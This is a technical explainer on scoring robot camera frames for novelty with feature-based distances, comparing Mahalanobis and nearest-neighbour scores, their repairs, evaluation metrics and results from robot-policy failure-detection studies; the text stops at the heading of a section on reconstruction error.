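# Feature-based novelty scores for robot camera and depth streams

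## What does it mean to score a robot's camera frame for novelty?

A novelty score is a number computed from a robot's camera frame that rises as the frame becomes less like the robot's training data. Such scores matter because many robots now run on learned controllers, called *policies*. To build a policy, engineers record demonstrations of a task and train a neural network to map camera images and the robot's own state (joint angles, gripper opening) to the demonstrator's actions. A policy that builds on a pretrained vision-language model and also takes a written instruction is a *vision-language-action model*, or VLA. Policies tend to work on scenes that resemble their demonstrations. On other scenes they may still work, or they may do something useless or dangerous, and failures are often hard to anticipate from the actions alone.

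A robot arm might learn to fold towels from demonstrations that show only white and grey towels, on one table under one set of lamps, and then be given a green towel. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, with a two-armed robot that folded towels and cleaned up spills. The training data for the spill task contained only white and grey towels, and the researchers then gave the robot a green one.

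### From frame to alarm

At time *t* the camera delivers a frame *x*ₜ, which contains about 150,000 numbers at a common input size of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel. An *encoder*, a neural network that condenses an image, maps the frame to a *feature vector* (or *embedding*) *z*ₜ = φ(*x*ₜ), typically a few hundred or a few thousand numbers long. The encoder can be the first stage of the policy or a general-purpose image network that somebody else trained. Before deployment, engineers run the same encoder over reference data, such as the demonstrations, and store the vectors or a summary of them. A scoring rule compares *z*ₜ with this reference and returns one number, *s*(*z*ₜ). If the number exceeds a threshold λ, the monitor raises an alarm, and the robot stops, calls a person or switches to a cautious behaviour.

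The comparison can be very plain. One rule that Xu and colleagues adapted from earlier work starts by compressing the training features with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which they vary most. It then groups the compressed vectors into 64 clusters and stores the centre of each. A new observation goes through the same compression, and its score is the distance to the nearest centre:

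*s*(*z*ₜ) = minₖ ‖*Pz*ₜ − *c*ₖ‖, for *k* = 1, …, 64,

where *P* stands for the compression and *c*ₖ for the centres. For the towel robot, some centres might sit among frames of a flat towel and others among frames of a half-folded one. A frame with the green towel lands at some distance from all of them. How far depends on how much the encoder's features vary with colour. Other rules rescale distance by the spread of the reference data, measure how badly a network rebuilds the input, estimate a probability density or compute an "energy", but the steps before and after them stay the same.

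The threshold λ usually comes from a *calibration set* of successful *rollouts*. A rollout is one attempt at the task, from start to success, failure or timeout. Engineers choose λ so that few of the successful rollouts would have set off the alarm, often using a statistical method called conformal prediction.

Comparing raw frames pixel by pixel is a poor way to score novelty, because the amount of pixel change doesn't reflect how much the change matters to the task. Sliding a white towel two centimetres along the table changes the pixels along every edge and crease, and a passing cloud changes nearly all 150,000 numbers in the frame, though the task is the same. A pair of scissors left on the towel changes only a small patch, even though the arm is about to fold them in. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, argue more generally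 for working on features because distances and distributions are hard to model for inputs with as many dimensions as an image. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, argue for using the policy's own encoder. The policy generates its actions from those features, so a deviation in them is more informative about coming failure than a deviation in the raw observation.

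The drawback is that if an encoder gives two frames the same vector, every score computed from that vector is also the same, however the frames differ. If the encoder drops colour, the monitor can't detect the green towel. That is a problem unless the policy ignores colour too, in which case it is desirable.

The idea is at least three decades old. In *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, Pomerleau trained a small network to steer a vehicle from a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and to reconstruct that image through a second set of outputs. The few units between input and output could encode only what recurred in training, such as road edges and lane markers. The network therefore reconstructed unfamiliar roads poorly, and Pomerleau treated a poor match as a sign that the steering was unreliable. He measured the match by correlation rather than plain pixel distance, because the mean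 and variance of an image can change while the road stays familiar. Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, used an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input, to recognise novel views during navigation and switch the robot to a safe behaviour. *Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection* (2020) applied anomaly detection to images from several kinds of sensor to judge which outdoor terrain a robot could cross.

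Novelty scores based on distances between feature vectors came from image classification. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) includes a 2018 detector that fits a Gaussian distribution to each class in the classifier's last hidden layer and measures how far a new image's features are from those distributions. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) applies a similar distance to the last-layer features of a VLA, relative to the model's finetuning data, and combines it with a check on whether successive action plans agree.

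### Changed appearance and new content

Data are *in-distribution* if they come from the same distribution as the reference data, and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) otherwise. Sinha and colleagues note, however, that researchers have not generally agreed on a precise definition and often leave their own implicit.

The literature on classifiers has settled on two main kinds of shift between training and test data, which *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines formally. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of images *p*(*x*) changes but the relation between image and label, *p*(*y* | *x*), stays fixed, so a dog photographed at night is still labeled a dog. Under *semantic shift*, the test images belong to classes that were not in the training set. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) applies the same distinction to 3D sensor data, again with categories as the labels.

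A towel-folding policy outputs motion, and it has no list of categories or of objects it "knows". Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, offer a workable substitute. They change one thing about a task and check whether the images change and whether an expert would have to act differently. A new colour for the handled object changes only the images, but a new size or shape also changes the required behaviour.

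For a policy, covariate shift means that the scene looks different but still determines the correct action in the same way. Examples are the green towel, a dimmed lamp and a nudged camera. Semantic shift means that the content is new (an unknown object, task or situation), so the correct action may differ, as when somebody puts down a T-shirt. Gao and colleagues use "semantic" differently, to mean that the language instruction has changed.

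The border is unclear in places. A towel lying at an odd angle requires different arm movements, so Gao and colleagues count it as a change of behaviour, even though nothing in the scene is new and the folding rule is the same. Some changes also aren't visible in the image. A towel of heavier cotton may look exactly like the others, and no image-based score can respond to it until the cloth starts to hang differently.

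*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats covariate shift and semantic shift as independent axes, which fits the towel table better than ranking the first as mild and the second as severe. A white T-shirt is new in content but ordinary in appearance under the usual lamps, while a pink lamp makes its appearance unusual too. A novelty score is a single number, and Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, criticise such scores for merging different kinds of shift.

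Researchers define "out-of-distribution" differently. Zhang and colleagues count covariate-shifted images as in-distribution, since a blurry dog should still count as a dog. Jaziri and colleagues count both covariate shift and semantic shift (unfamiliar content) as out-of-distribution. The broader definition suits robots, because a policy can fail on a scene that looks strange even when its content is familiar.

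### Unusual, new, or about to fail

An alarm on the green towel could mean that the frame is unusual compared with the reference data, that the content of the scene is new, or that the policy will fail. A feature-based score measures the first, within the limits of its encoder, but people who install a monitor mostly want to know whether the policy will fail.

The answers can easily differ. If the lamp is dimmed, the frame is unusual, but its content is not new and the arm may fold the towel without trouble. This is *benign novelty*: an out-of-distribution (OOD) observation on which the policy still succeeds. Römer and colleagues criticise pure OOD detectors for flagging any novel situation, including those to which the policy can generalise. A policy can also fail on an in-distribution observation. Xu and colleagues point out that a policy that samples its actions from a learned distribution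 can fail by drawing a bad sample. Sinha and colleagues add that even when training and deployment data come from the same distribution, a model may do badly on rare inputs that its finite training set hardly covered.

Covariate shift can still make a policy fail. A person would handle a green towel just like a white one, so by the expert test this is the mildest kind of change, but Xu and colleagues' robot typically failed with the green towel. The expert test depends only on the task, so it doesn't show whether a particular policy can handle the change.

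One reason to use novelty as a warning is that failures are hard to collect. They can damage the robot and its surroundings, and they are too varied to list in advance, whereas demonstrations and successful rollouts are already available. Xu and colleagues reason that if the training data contain only successes, a failing rollout should eventually look out-of-distribution. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes how a small prediction error can bring the robot into a state that its demonstrations never visited, where the next prediction is worse. For example, a badly gripped corner leads to a crooked fold, which produces frames unlike any in the reference set. Novelty is therefore evidence of failure, but the strength of that evidence has to be measured for each robot.

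Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, close the gap by definition. For them a new set of environments 𝒟′ is out-of-distribution only if the policy's expected cost there exceeds its expected cost on the training environments 𝒟:

*C*(𝒟′) > *C*(𝒟).

If cost is 1 for a botched fold and 0 for a good one, green towels are OOD exactly when the arm botches them more often than the towels it was trained on. Changes of colour and lighting that the policy tolerates don't count as OOD, as Farid and colleagues intend. But their detector judges a batch of attempts, and the cost of each is available only after it ends. A feature score is available at every frame, before anything has gone wrong, but it measures only how closely the frame resembles the training data.

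### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose that the towel robot makes 100 attempts with a monitor running, and that the counts (invented here) come out as follows.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed rollouts | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Successful rollouts | 8 | 72 | 80 |

The *detection rate*, or true positive rate (TPR), is the share of failures that the monitor flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of successes that it flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of successes that it doesn't flag, here 90%. *Balanced accuracy* is the mean of TPR and TNR, here 82.5%. Because 80 of these 100 rollouts are successes, a monitor that never raised an alarm would have an ordinary accuracy of 80%, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

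The share of alarms that are false can be much higher than the false-alarm rate. In the table, the false-alarm rate is 10%, but 8 of the 23 alarms are false, about a third. If the robot improved and failed in only 2 of 100 attempts, the same two rates would produce about ten false alarms for every one or two real ones.

The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per frame or per rollout. A rollout may last 300 frames, and many monitors flag the whole rollout if a single frame crosses the threshold. If 1% of ordinary frames crossed it independently, about 95% of successful rollouts would contain a false alarm. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring frames resemble each other, but the per-frame and per-rollout rates are still very different quantities. What the monitor is meant to detect matters even more. If it flags the green towel and the arm folds the towel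 neatly, the flag counts as a correct detection in a study of novel frames but as a false alarm in a study of failures.

Unlike these rates, AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, such as a failure, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If two failures score 0.9 and 0.4, and three successes score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the failure scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1.0 is perfect separation. A high AUROC means that some threshold would separate the cases fairly well, but engineers may not be able to find that threshold before failures occur.

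Papers also differ in which class they call positive, and this changes the meaning of a popular metric, FPR95, which is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, call familiar data positive, as do *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) and *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks* (2023). Their FPR95 is the share of novel inputs missed when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Zhang and colleagues call OOD data positive, so their threshold catches 95% of novel inputs and FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged as novel. For Xu and colleagues, the positive class is a failed rollout, so a false positive is a successful rollout that the monitor flagged.

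The same detector can look good or poor on FPR95 depending on which class is treated as positive. Imagine that 90 of 100 novel frames score far above every familiar frame, while the other 10 are scattered evenly among the familiar scores. With familiar data as the positive class, FPR95 is just under 10%. With novel data as the positive class, the threshold has to drop halfway down the familiar scores to catch five of the ten scattered frames, so FPR95 is 50%. AUROC is the same either way if the sign of the score flips along with the labels.

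## How do Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances score a frame, and where do they disagree?

The two simplest novelty scores are the Mahalanobis distance, which compares a frame's feature vector with the mean and spread of all the training features, and the nearest-neighbour distance, which compares it with only the few most similar stored training frames. The two can rank the same pair of frames in opposite order, and published comparisons differ on which is the better detector.

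### The Mahalanobis distance

If a single feature has mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training frames, then |*z* − μ|/σ is the number of standard deviations between a new value *z* and the mean. A deviation of 0.1 is only 0.1 standard deviations when σ is 1, but it is ten standard deviations when σ is 0.01.

With hundreds of features, correlation becomes a problem. When the gripper moves left, many entries of the feature vector change together, and scoring each one separately would count the same movement many times over. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this with the covariance matrix Σ, which is the average of (*z*ᵢ − μ)(*z*ᵢ − μ)ᵀ over the *N* training vectors *z*ᵢ (μ is now the mean vector). The eigenvectors of Σ are perpendicular directions along which the training features are uncorrelated, and its eigenvalues *v*₁, *v*₂, … are the variances along them. Let *a*ᵢ be the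 component of *z* − μ along direction *i*. Dividing each component by its standard deviation and adding the squares gives

*D*² = *a*₁²/*v*₁ + *a*₂²/*v*₂ + …,

with one term for each of the *d* feature dimensions. In matrix form this is

*D*(*z*)² = (*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ).

If the training features followed a Gaussian distribution with this mean and covariance, the log-density at *z* would be a constant minus *D*²/2, so a larger distance would always mean a less probable vector. Some papers report *D* and others *D*², but both rank the frames in the same order.

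A toy training set with two features has four points at (−3, 1), (−3, −1), (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their mean is (0, 0), the variance is 9 horizontally and 1 vertically, and the features are uncorrelated. A new point at (3, 3) has a Mahalanobis distance of √(9/9 + 9/1) = √10, or about 3.16. Each training point has a distance of √2, about 1.41, and a new point at (0, 0) has a distance of 0. The score therefore ranks (0, 0) as more typical than the training data, even though no training point lies within three units of it.

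The √2 arises because *D*², averaged over the training set, always equals *d*, the number of dimensions. With about a thousand features, an ordinary frame therefore has a distance of around 32, and a distance near 0 would be very unusual.

### Why robot video is hard on the covariance

With 1,056 features, as in one of the robot studies below, the covariance matrix has 558,096 distinct entries. If the training vectors don't outnumber the dimensions, some directions have zero variance, so the matrix is singular and Σ⁻¹ doesn't exist.

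Robot data can have this problem even with thousands of frames, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Five minutes of demonstrations at ten frames a second give 3,000 frames, but a two-second pause contributes 20 copies of the same picture. If only one frame in ten adds anything, the data amount to about 300 independent vectors, and in the other 750 or so directions the covariance matrix contains little except noise. Software will often invert such a matrix without raising an error, so the problem can go unnoticed.

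Dividing by small variances can make the Mahalanobis distance misleadingly large. Suppose the training features have a standard deviation of 0.01 in some direction, and a new frame deviates from their mean by 0.1. That direction alone adds 0.1²/0.01² = 100 to *D*², a hundred times as much as a deviation of 1 in a direction with unit variance. If an engineer recorded all the towel-folding robot's demonstrations in one afternoon, a direction that encodes brightness might have almost no variance, and the next morning's light would then produce a very large distance.

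Even when frames are independent and Gaussian, a covariance fitted to too few of them makes new frames look novel. The average *D*² is *d* for the training frames, but it is larger by a factor of roughly *N*/(*N* − *d*) for new frames from the same distribution. With 1,056 features, that factor is 1.5 for 3,000 training frames, 3.4 for 1,500 and about 25 for 1,100. Engineers who set a threshold on the frames used for fitting would get false alarms on ordinary scenes.

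### Repairing the estimate

The simplest repair is to replace Σ with Σ + ε*I*, where *I* is the identity matrix and ε is a small positive number. Every variance rises by ε, so no direction can have a weight above 1/ε. In the brightness example, ε = 0.01 cuts the contribution from 100 to about 1. Choosing ε means judging which small variances are real. If ε is very large, all directions count equally and the score becomes an ordinary Euclidean distance from the mean.

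Robust estimation reduces the influence of odd frames in the training set, such as those where someone's hand crosses the picture. The minimum covariance determinant method looks for the subset of frames with the most compact spread and estimates the mean and covariance from that subset. It doesn't help with a shortage of data, since it discards some frames. A common rule of thumb is to have at least five observations per dimension, which for 1,056 features means more than 5,000 independent frames.

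Principal component analysis (PCA) removes the low-variance directions. This makes the covariance matrix invertible, but the discarded directions may be the ones that distinguish novel frames. In the toy example, keeping only the horizontal direction gives (3, 3) a distance of 1, the same as every training point. *Dissecting Mahalanobis* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) tested this on image networks by adding directions to the distance one at a time, starting from either end of the variance ranking. One vision transformer detected novel images best with only the lower-variance half of its directions. So the directions that are hardest to estimate from robot video can also be the most informative, and there is no general rule for how many to keep.

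Another repair concerns the length of the feature vectors. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examined 44 networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs into 1,000 object classes. High-dimensional Gaussian feature vectors of one class should all have nearly the same length, but in many of the networks the lengths varied strongly, both within and between classes. Short vectors got small distances whether or not the image was familiar. Black or single-colour images, much like those a robot gets from a covered lens or a failed lamp, activate a network only weakly, so their vectors are short and they could pass as familiar. On 17 synthetic tests with images of this sort, the plain Mahalanobis distance failed 10 with one network and 14 with another.

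To fix this, Müller and Hein divide every feature vector by its length, both before fitting the mean and covariance and when scoring. The same two networks then failed none of the 17 tests. Across the 44 networks, the average share of novel images missed, at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones, fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. A few networks whose vector lengths were already well-behaved did slightly worse. Janiak and colleagues generalise the step with an adjustable exponent β, where 0 leaves the vectors unchanged and 1 fully normalises them, and predict a suitable value from familiar data only.

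The last repair needs classes. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) starts from the observation that the plain distance often fails on novel images that closely resemble the familiar ones. It fits one mean per class with a shared covariance, fits a second Gaussian to all the data regardless of class, and scores an image by the difference:

*D*²(relative) = min over classes *c* of *D*²(class *c*) − *D*²(all data).

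Anything that is equally unusual under both fits cancels out. In the toy example, if the two left-hand points form one class and the two right-hand points the other, with ε = 0.1 added to each variance, the point (0, 0) now scores 90. The point (3, 3) scores −0.99, the same as a training point, because its vertical deviation contributes equally to both terms. This cancellation is useful if the vertical direction encodes lamp brightness, but dangerous if it encodes dirt on the lens.

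Janiak and colleagues found that the relative distance helped most with networks that had general pretraining but no fine-tuning on the familiar classes, as is true of many encoders that roboticists reuse. But a robot's frames have no class labels, so engineers would have to group them by task or phase. With a single group, the two fits are identical and every frame scores zero.

### Mahalanobis monitors on robots

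In *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training*, Moletta, Welle and colleagues (2025) used the Mahalanobis distance to study when a human operator should take over from a policy controlling a robot arm that scoops rice from a full bowl into an empty one. Each observation combined two 512-number image embeddings and two 16-number embeddings of the robot's pose into a vector of 1,056 numbers, which the policy also used to generate its actions. They estimated the mean and covariance with the minimum covariance determinant method.

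One policy learned from 20 demonstrations, others from 40 and 60, and two more from mixtures of demonstrations and operator corrections. The 20-demonstration policy had the highest average distance and the worst results, averaging 4.0 grams of rice in 45 seconds. In one trial, its distance peaked at about 160 around the time the spoon strayed outside the target bowl, and the robot then stayed stuck until the end. Two stronger policies began the same trial at distances of around 40 and stayed far lower than the 20-demonstration policy.

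The expected distance is √1,056, or about 32, so a distance of 40 is close to ordinary and 160 is about five times the expected value. A difference between two policies is less reliable evidence than a jump within one policy's rollout. Each policy has its own encoder, and Moletta and colleagues fitted a separate mean and covariance for each, so the distances aren't on a common scale. The policy with 20 demonstrations also had the fewest frames for its fit, which by itself inflates the distance of new frames.

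The distance also failed to distinguish good policies from each other. The best policy moved 49.2 grams on average and another moved 41.0 grams, but their distance profiles were similar. Both profiles peaked near the end of the trial, probably because the robot stopped abruptly and shook the camera. Moletta and colleagues conclude that the distance is better at marking bad states, such as getting stuck, than at predicting the final result. They didn't set an alarm threshold, so the study gives no detection or false-alarm rate.

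*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* applies the Mahalanobis distance to the policy's encoding of a point cloud (a set of 3D points measured by a depth sensor) and triggers a warning when the accumulated score crosses a threshold. In its experiments, this distance was more stable than the alternatives. Adding the position of the robot's hand to the features made no difference.

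Large policies add another difficulty because many vision-language-action models produce motion by *flow matching*, which refines random noise over several steps into a short sequence of future actions. The last-layer features therefore depend on the noise and the refinement step as well as the scene, so the same frame would get a different score each time. To avoid this, the last-layer Mahalanobis distance in *VLA-FAIL* uses one fixed noise sample for every frame and reads the features at the first refinement step. Pure noise is a normal input at that step whatever the camera shows, so fixing the sample doesn't itself make a frame look novel.

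The last layer holds *H* feature vectors, called tokens, one for each future action. VLA-FAIL computes a separate mean μₕ and covariance Σₕ for each token position from the data used to fine-tune the policy, adds a small multiple of the identity, and takes the largest squared distance:

*s* = maxₕ (*f*ₕ − μₕ)ᵀ (Σₕ + ε*I*)⁻¹ (*f*ₕ − μₕ), for *h* = 1, …, *H*,

where *f*ₕ is the feature vector at position *h*. Because of the maximum, one unlikely token is enough to raise the alarm.

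Fitting a separate mean and covariance for each position worked better than pooling all positions. On a real task called Mixer, it raised the area under the precision-recall curve (1.0 is perfect) from 0.74 to 0.98 with X-VLA, a fairly small vision-language-action model. This is probably because predicting the tenth action ahead requires different features from predicting the first.

The evidence for fixing the noise is indirect but strong. The same measure fell from 0.73 to 0.49 when a different, learned novelty score used features from random noise and all refinement steps. A single fixed sample can still happen to give poor results. On a kitchen task with π0.5, a larger model from the company Physical Intelligence, the confidence interval over three random seeds ran from 0.41 to 0.82.

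Computing the statistics for one task took three minutes after about an hour of feature extraction. The whole monitor, including a check on the actions, added only 1 to 3 milliseconds to each prediction. These last-layer features also depend on the instruction and the robot's state, so a high score may not come from the image.

### The nearest-neighbour distance

Nearest-neighbour scores skip the fitting. The monitor stores the training vectors and measures how far a new one is from the closest of them. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, introduced the standard form for neural-network features. They scale every vector to length 1, sort the stored vectors by their Euclidean distance from the new vector *z*, and use the distance to the *k*-th one:

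*r*ₖ(*z*) = ‖*z* − *z*₍ₖ₎‖.

A common variant averages the distances to the *k* nearest vectors, and Sun and colleagues found that it works about as well. Normalising the vectors matters much more, because without it the share of novel images that their detector missed rose by about 61 percentage points. Familiar images tended to have longer vectors and so lay far apart.

For vectors of length 1, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity rank neighbours identically, because ‖*u* − *v*‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between *u* and *v*. A cosine score is therefore the same nearest-neighbour score on a different scale.

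*Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) describes a robot that reaches for a door handle and scores each wrist-camera image by its distance to the nearest stored feature vector. The stored vectors come from images of the trained policy's normal runs. These runs have an advantage over human demonstrations because a policy often moves a little differently from its demonstrator, and those differences then count as familiar.

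Near-duplicate frames change the meaning of *k* in the nearest-neighbour score, though they cause no numerical failure. If a demonstration contains 20 almost identical frames, all ten nearest neighbours of a new frame may come from the same second of that demonstration. The score then reflects one occurrence of the situation, which is weaker support than ten separate demonstrations would give. A threshold based on the training frames would also be far too strict, because each has a near-duplicate a tenth of a second away.

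The storage needed for nearest-neighbour search grows with the training data. Fifty demonstrations of 300 frames each, with 1,056 features per frame, take up about 63 megabytes. A plain search then needs 15,000 distance calculations for each new frame, which is easy for a modern processor. A million stored frames take up 4.2 gigabytes. A single covariance matrix for the same features takes up about 4.5 megabytes, however long the training video is.

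Keeping only a random sample of the training images is one way to save space. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues kept 1% of them, reduced *k* from 1,000 to 10, and missed 39.2% of novel images, compared with 38.5% using the full set. The time per image fell from 10.5 to 7.0 milliseconds. Robot video is more repetitive than ImageNet, so sampling should add few misses there too, except for brief events. If the grasp lasts half a second in each of the 50 demonstrations, it fills about 250 of the 15,000 frames, and a 1% sample would keep two or three of them.

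The k-means score of Xu and colleagues thins the stored frames more systematically, by keeping 64 cluster centres instead of the frames themselves. With a single centre, it would be the Euclidean distance to the mean, and with as many centres as frames, it would be the nearest-neighbour distance. The score depends only on the distance to the nearest centre, so it ignores the shape and spread of each cluster.

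### Opposite rankings

In the toy example, the nearest training point to (0, 0) is √10, or 3.16, away. The nearest one to (3, 3) is (3, 1), which is 2.0 away.

| New point | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 3.16 |
| (3, 3) | 3.16 | 2.0 |

The Mahalanobis distance ranks (3, 3) as more novel than (0, 0), while the nearest-neighbour distance ranks them the other way round. With two k-means centres, at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), both points score 3.0, so the method can't separate them.

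A robot task easily produces this layout because it has phases. The left-hand points could be frames in which the towel lies flat, and the right-hand points frames in which it is folded. The point (0, 0) is then halfway between the phases, in a region the robot normally skips. A frame there might show the towel hanging in a heap that looks a bit like both states, perhaps because the gripper has lost the corner. The Mahalanobis distance gives this frame the best possible score because it measures from a mean that belongs to neither phase.

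The point (3, 3) belongs to a known phase but deviates in a direction in which the training data hardly vary, as a frame might under dimmer lamps. Its nearest-neighbour distance of 2.0 is no larger than the distance between (3, 1) and (3, −1), so that score hardly marks it as novel. The Mahalanobis distance magnifies the deviation, which is useful if the vertical direction encodes a small gap between gripper and cloth. The nearest-neighbour score is more appropriate if that direction encodes brightness, because the change is then harmless.

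Fitting several Gaussians and measuring the distance to the nearest one keeps the sensitivity to direction and avoids the misplaced mean. With one Gaussian per phase and ε = 0.1, (0, 0) is 9.5 away and (3, 3) is 2.9 away, so the order now matches the nearest-neighbour order. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) uses such a mixture in a tool for humanoid shop robots, although it scores encoded joint positions instead of images. The tool also reports how far each joint is from its usual range, so an operator can see which joint caused the alarm. A mixture needs enough frames to estimate each component, and robot video has few independent frames.

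Phases also reveal an apparent error in the formula printed in *Adapting by Analogy* (Gupta, Admoni and Bajcsy, 2025), which lets a robot ask an expert for help when its observation is unlike the training data. The printed score is the *minimum* cosine similarity between the new observation and all the training observations, and the robot treats the observation as normal if this score exceeds a threshold. The minimum picks out the least similar training frame. In the toy example, (3, 1) points in exactly the opposite direction to (−3, −1), so every training point scores −1, the lowest possible value, while the unfamiliar (3, 3) scores −0.89 and counts as more normal than the training data.

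A nearest neighbour is the most similar frame, so the formula should use a maximum instead of the printed minimum. With that change, the training points score 1 and (3, 3) scores 0.89, as they should. A minimum would be correct for cosine *distances* if the threshold test were also reversed, so the printed version may mix the two conventions.

### Which distance detects more?

On image classification benchmarks, the better score has varied between experiments. Sun and colleagues compared the two on a standard network trained on ImageNet, where nearest neighbours missed 54.7% of novel images and the Mahalanobis distance missed 87.4%. They attribute the difference to the Mahalanobis distance's assumption that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution, which their features failed in a statistical test. Müller and Hein got the opposite result on average over their 44 networks, with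 nearest neighbours missing 48.9%, the plain Mahalanobis distance 42.5% and the normalised version 34.9%.

The ranking depends heavily on the network. One of the 44 networks was trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together. With that network, the plain Mahalanobis distance missed 95.5%, nearest neighbours 47.0% and the normalised Mahalanobis distance 44.5%. With a network based on SigLIP, an image encoder trained to match pictures with captions, the plain Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours were nearly tied, missing 28.8% and 28.7%. These results come from photographs with class labels, which provide a thousand separate means for calculating the Mahalanobis distance.

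In *DistAL*, O'Mahoney and Havoutis (2026) ran the comparison on a robot policy, testing how well the scores detect failure. They recorded rollouts of π0.5 in LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and in LIBERO-plus, which adds changes including camera, light, texture and layout. They also recorded two real tasks in which a pair of arms pulled the lid off a pen or unplugged an ethernet cable. Their nearest-neighbour score is the mean distance to the ten closest training frames, measured on features from the policy's own fine-tuned SigLIP encoder. They scored each rollout by averaging over all its frames, which worked better than taking the maximum.

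They compared this with a Mahalanobis distance on the same features and a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative network that estimates how likely a feature vector is. They also tried nearest neighbours on the image tokens output by the policy's language model, and the variation among 16 action samples. Each cell below gives the AUROC for predicting failure, first per rollout and then per timestep.

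| Score | LIBERO | LIBERO-plus | Pen lid | Ethernet cable | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, SigLIP | 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.84 / 0.76 | 0.66 / 0.56 | 0.94 / 0.65 | 0.82 / 0.67 |
| VAE, SigLIP | 0.71 / 0.64 | 0.80 / 0.73 | 0.70 / 0.59 | 0.94 / 0.64 | 0.79 / 0.65 |
| Mahalanobis, SigLIP | 0.64 / 0.57 | 0.75 / 0.64 | 0.59 / 0.52 | 0.86 / 0.58 | 0.71 / 0.58 |
| Action variation | 0.60 / 0.52 | 0.68 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.45 | 0.54 / 0.49 | 0.58 / 0.51 |
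| Nearest neighbours, language-model image tokens | 0.31 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.53 | 0.66 / 0.56 | 0.76 / 0.56 | 0.57 / 0.51 |

The nearest-neighbour distance beat the Mahalanobis distance in all four settings. Both used the same features, so the difference comes from the distance, not the encoder. A plausible explanation is that a rollout moves through phases, tracing a path through feature space that a single Gaussian fits badly. But O'Mahoney and Havoutis tested only one version of the Mahalanobis distance, and normalisation or a mixture of Gaussians might have narrowed the gap. The nearest-neighbour distance's lead over the VAE is small, and a gap of a few hundredths means little on the real tasks, which have about 50 rollouts each.

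The choice of features mattered even more than the choice of distance. On LIBERO, the language-model tokens gave an AUROC of 0.31, so failed rollouts usually scored as *more* familiar than successful ones.

The per-timestep values are much lower, and a monitor that has to act during a rollout depends on them. Early frames of a failed rollout often look just like early frames of a successful one, yet they are labelled "failure". The rollout averages may also slightly overstate how well the scores detect failure. All the scores drifted towards greater novelty as an episode went on, probably because final states are more varied than initial ones. Failed rollouts often continue until the timeout, so they may contain more of these late frames and have a higher average for that reason alone.

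O'Mahoney and Havoutis built the score to use as a training reward. At each step, the robot's reward was the negative of its distance from the training data. They kept a large penalty for failure and used the combined reward to teach π0.5 which of its past actions to favour. Across the simulated tests, success rose from 75.1% to 78.4%, compared with 77.2% for the same method with a plain success-or-failure reward. The distance reward helped most when the camera had moved or the textures had changed. Under changed lighting and image noise, it did about two points worse than the plain reward. That difference is within the variation between training runs, but it is also consistent with the score penalising harmless changes in appearance.

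When the layout or the instruction changed, both rewards made the policy 11 to 14 points worse than it had been before. O'Mahoney and Havoutis suspect that such changes alter the correct behaviour but leave the image close to the training data. If so, an image distance would not detect them.

The two real tasks differ in the same way. When the robot fails with the ethernet cable, the cable is still plugged in or an arm has missed the port, and both are visible in the image. Nearest neighbours reached an AUROC of 0.94 per rollout, and training with the distance raised success from 46% to 87%, compared with 72% for the plain reward. With the pen, the gripper typically closes on the lid correctly and then slips when it pulls. The slip depends on force and friction, so the frames look like those of a good grasp until the lid fails to come off. The AUROC per timestep was 0.56, barely above chance.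 Success rose only from 42% to 52%, which is too close to the plain reward's 48% to count as a difference over 50 attempts.

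## How do reconstruction error and learned density models score a frame?

Reconstruction and density scores both come from a neural network trained only on familiar frames. A reconstruction score measures how badly the network rebuilds a new frame from a compressed copy, and a density score estimates how probable the frame is under the training distribution. Neither method needs the training frames after training or assumes that the features form one Gaussian cloud. Novel frames often get a high reconstruction error or a low estimated probability, but this is not guaranteed, because training constrains the network's output only on familiar frames.

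### Rebuilding the image

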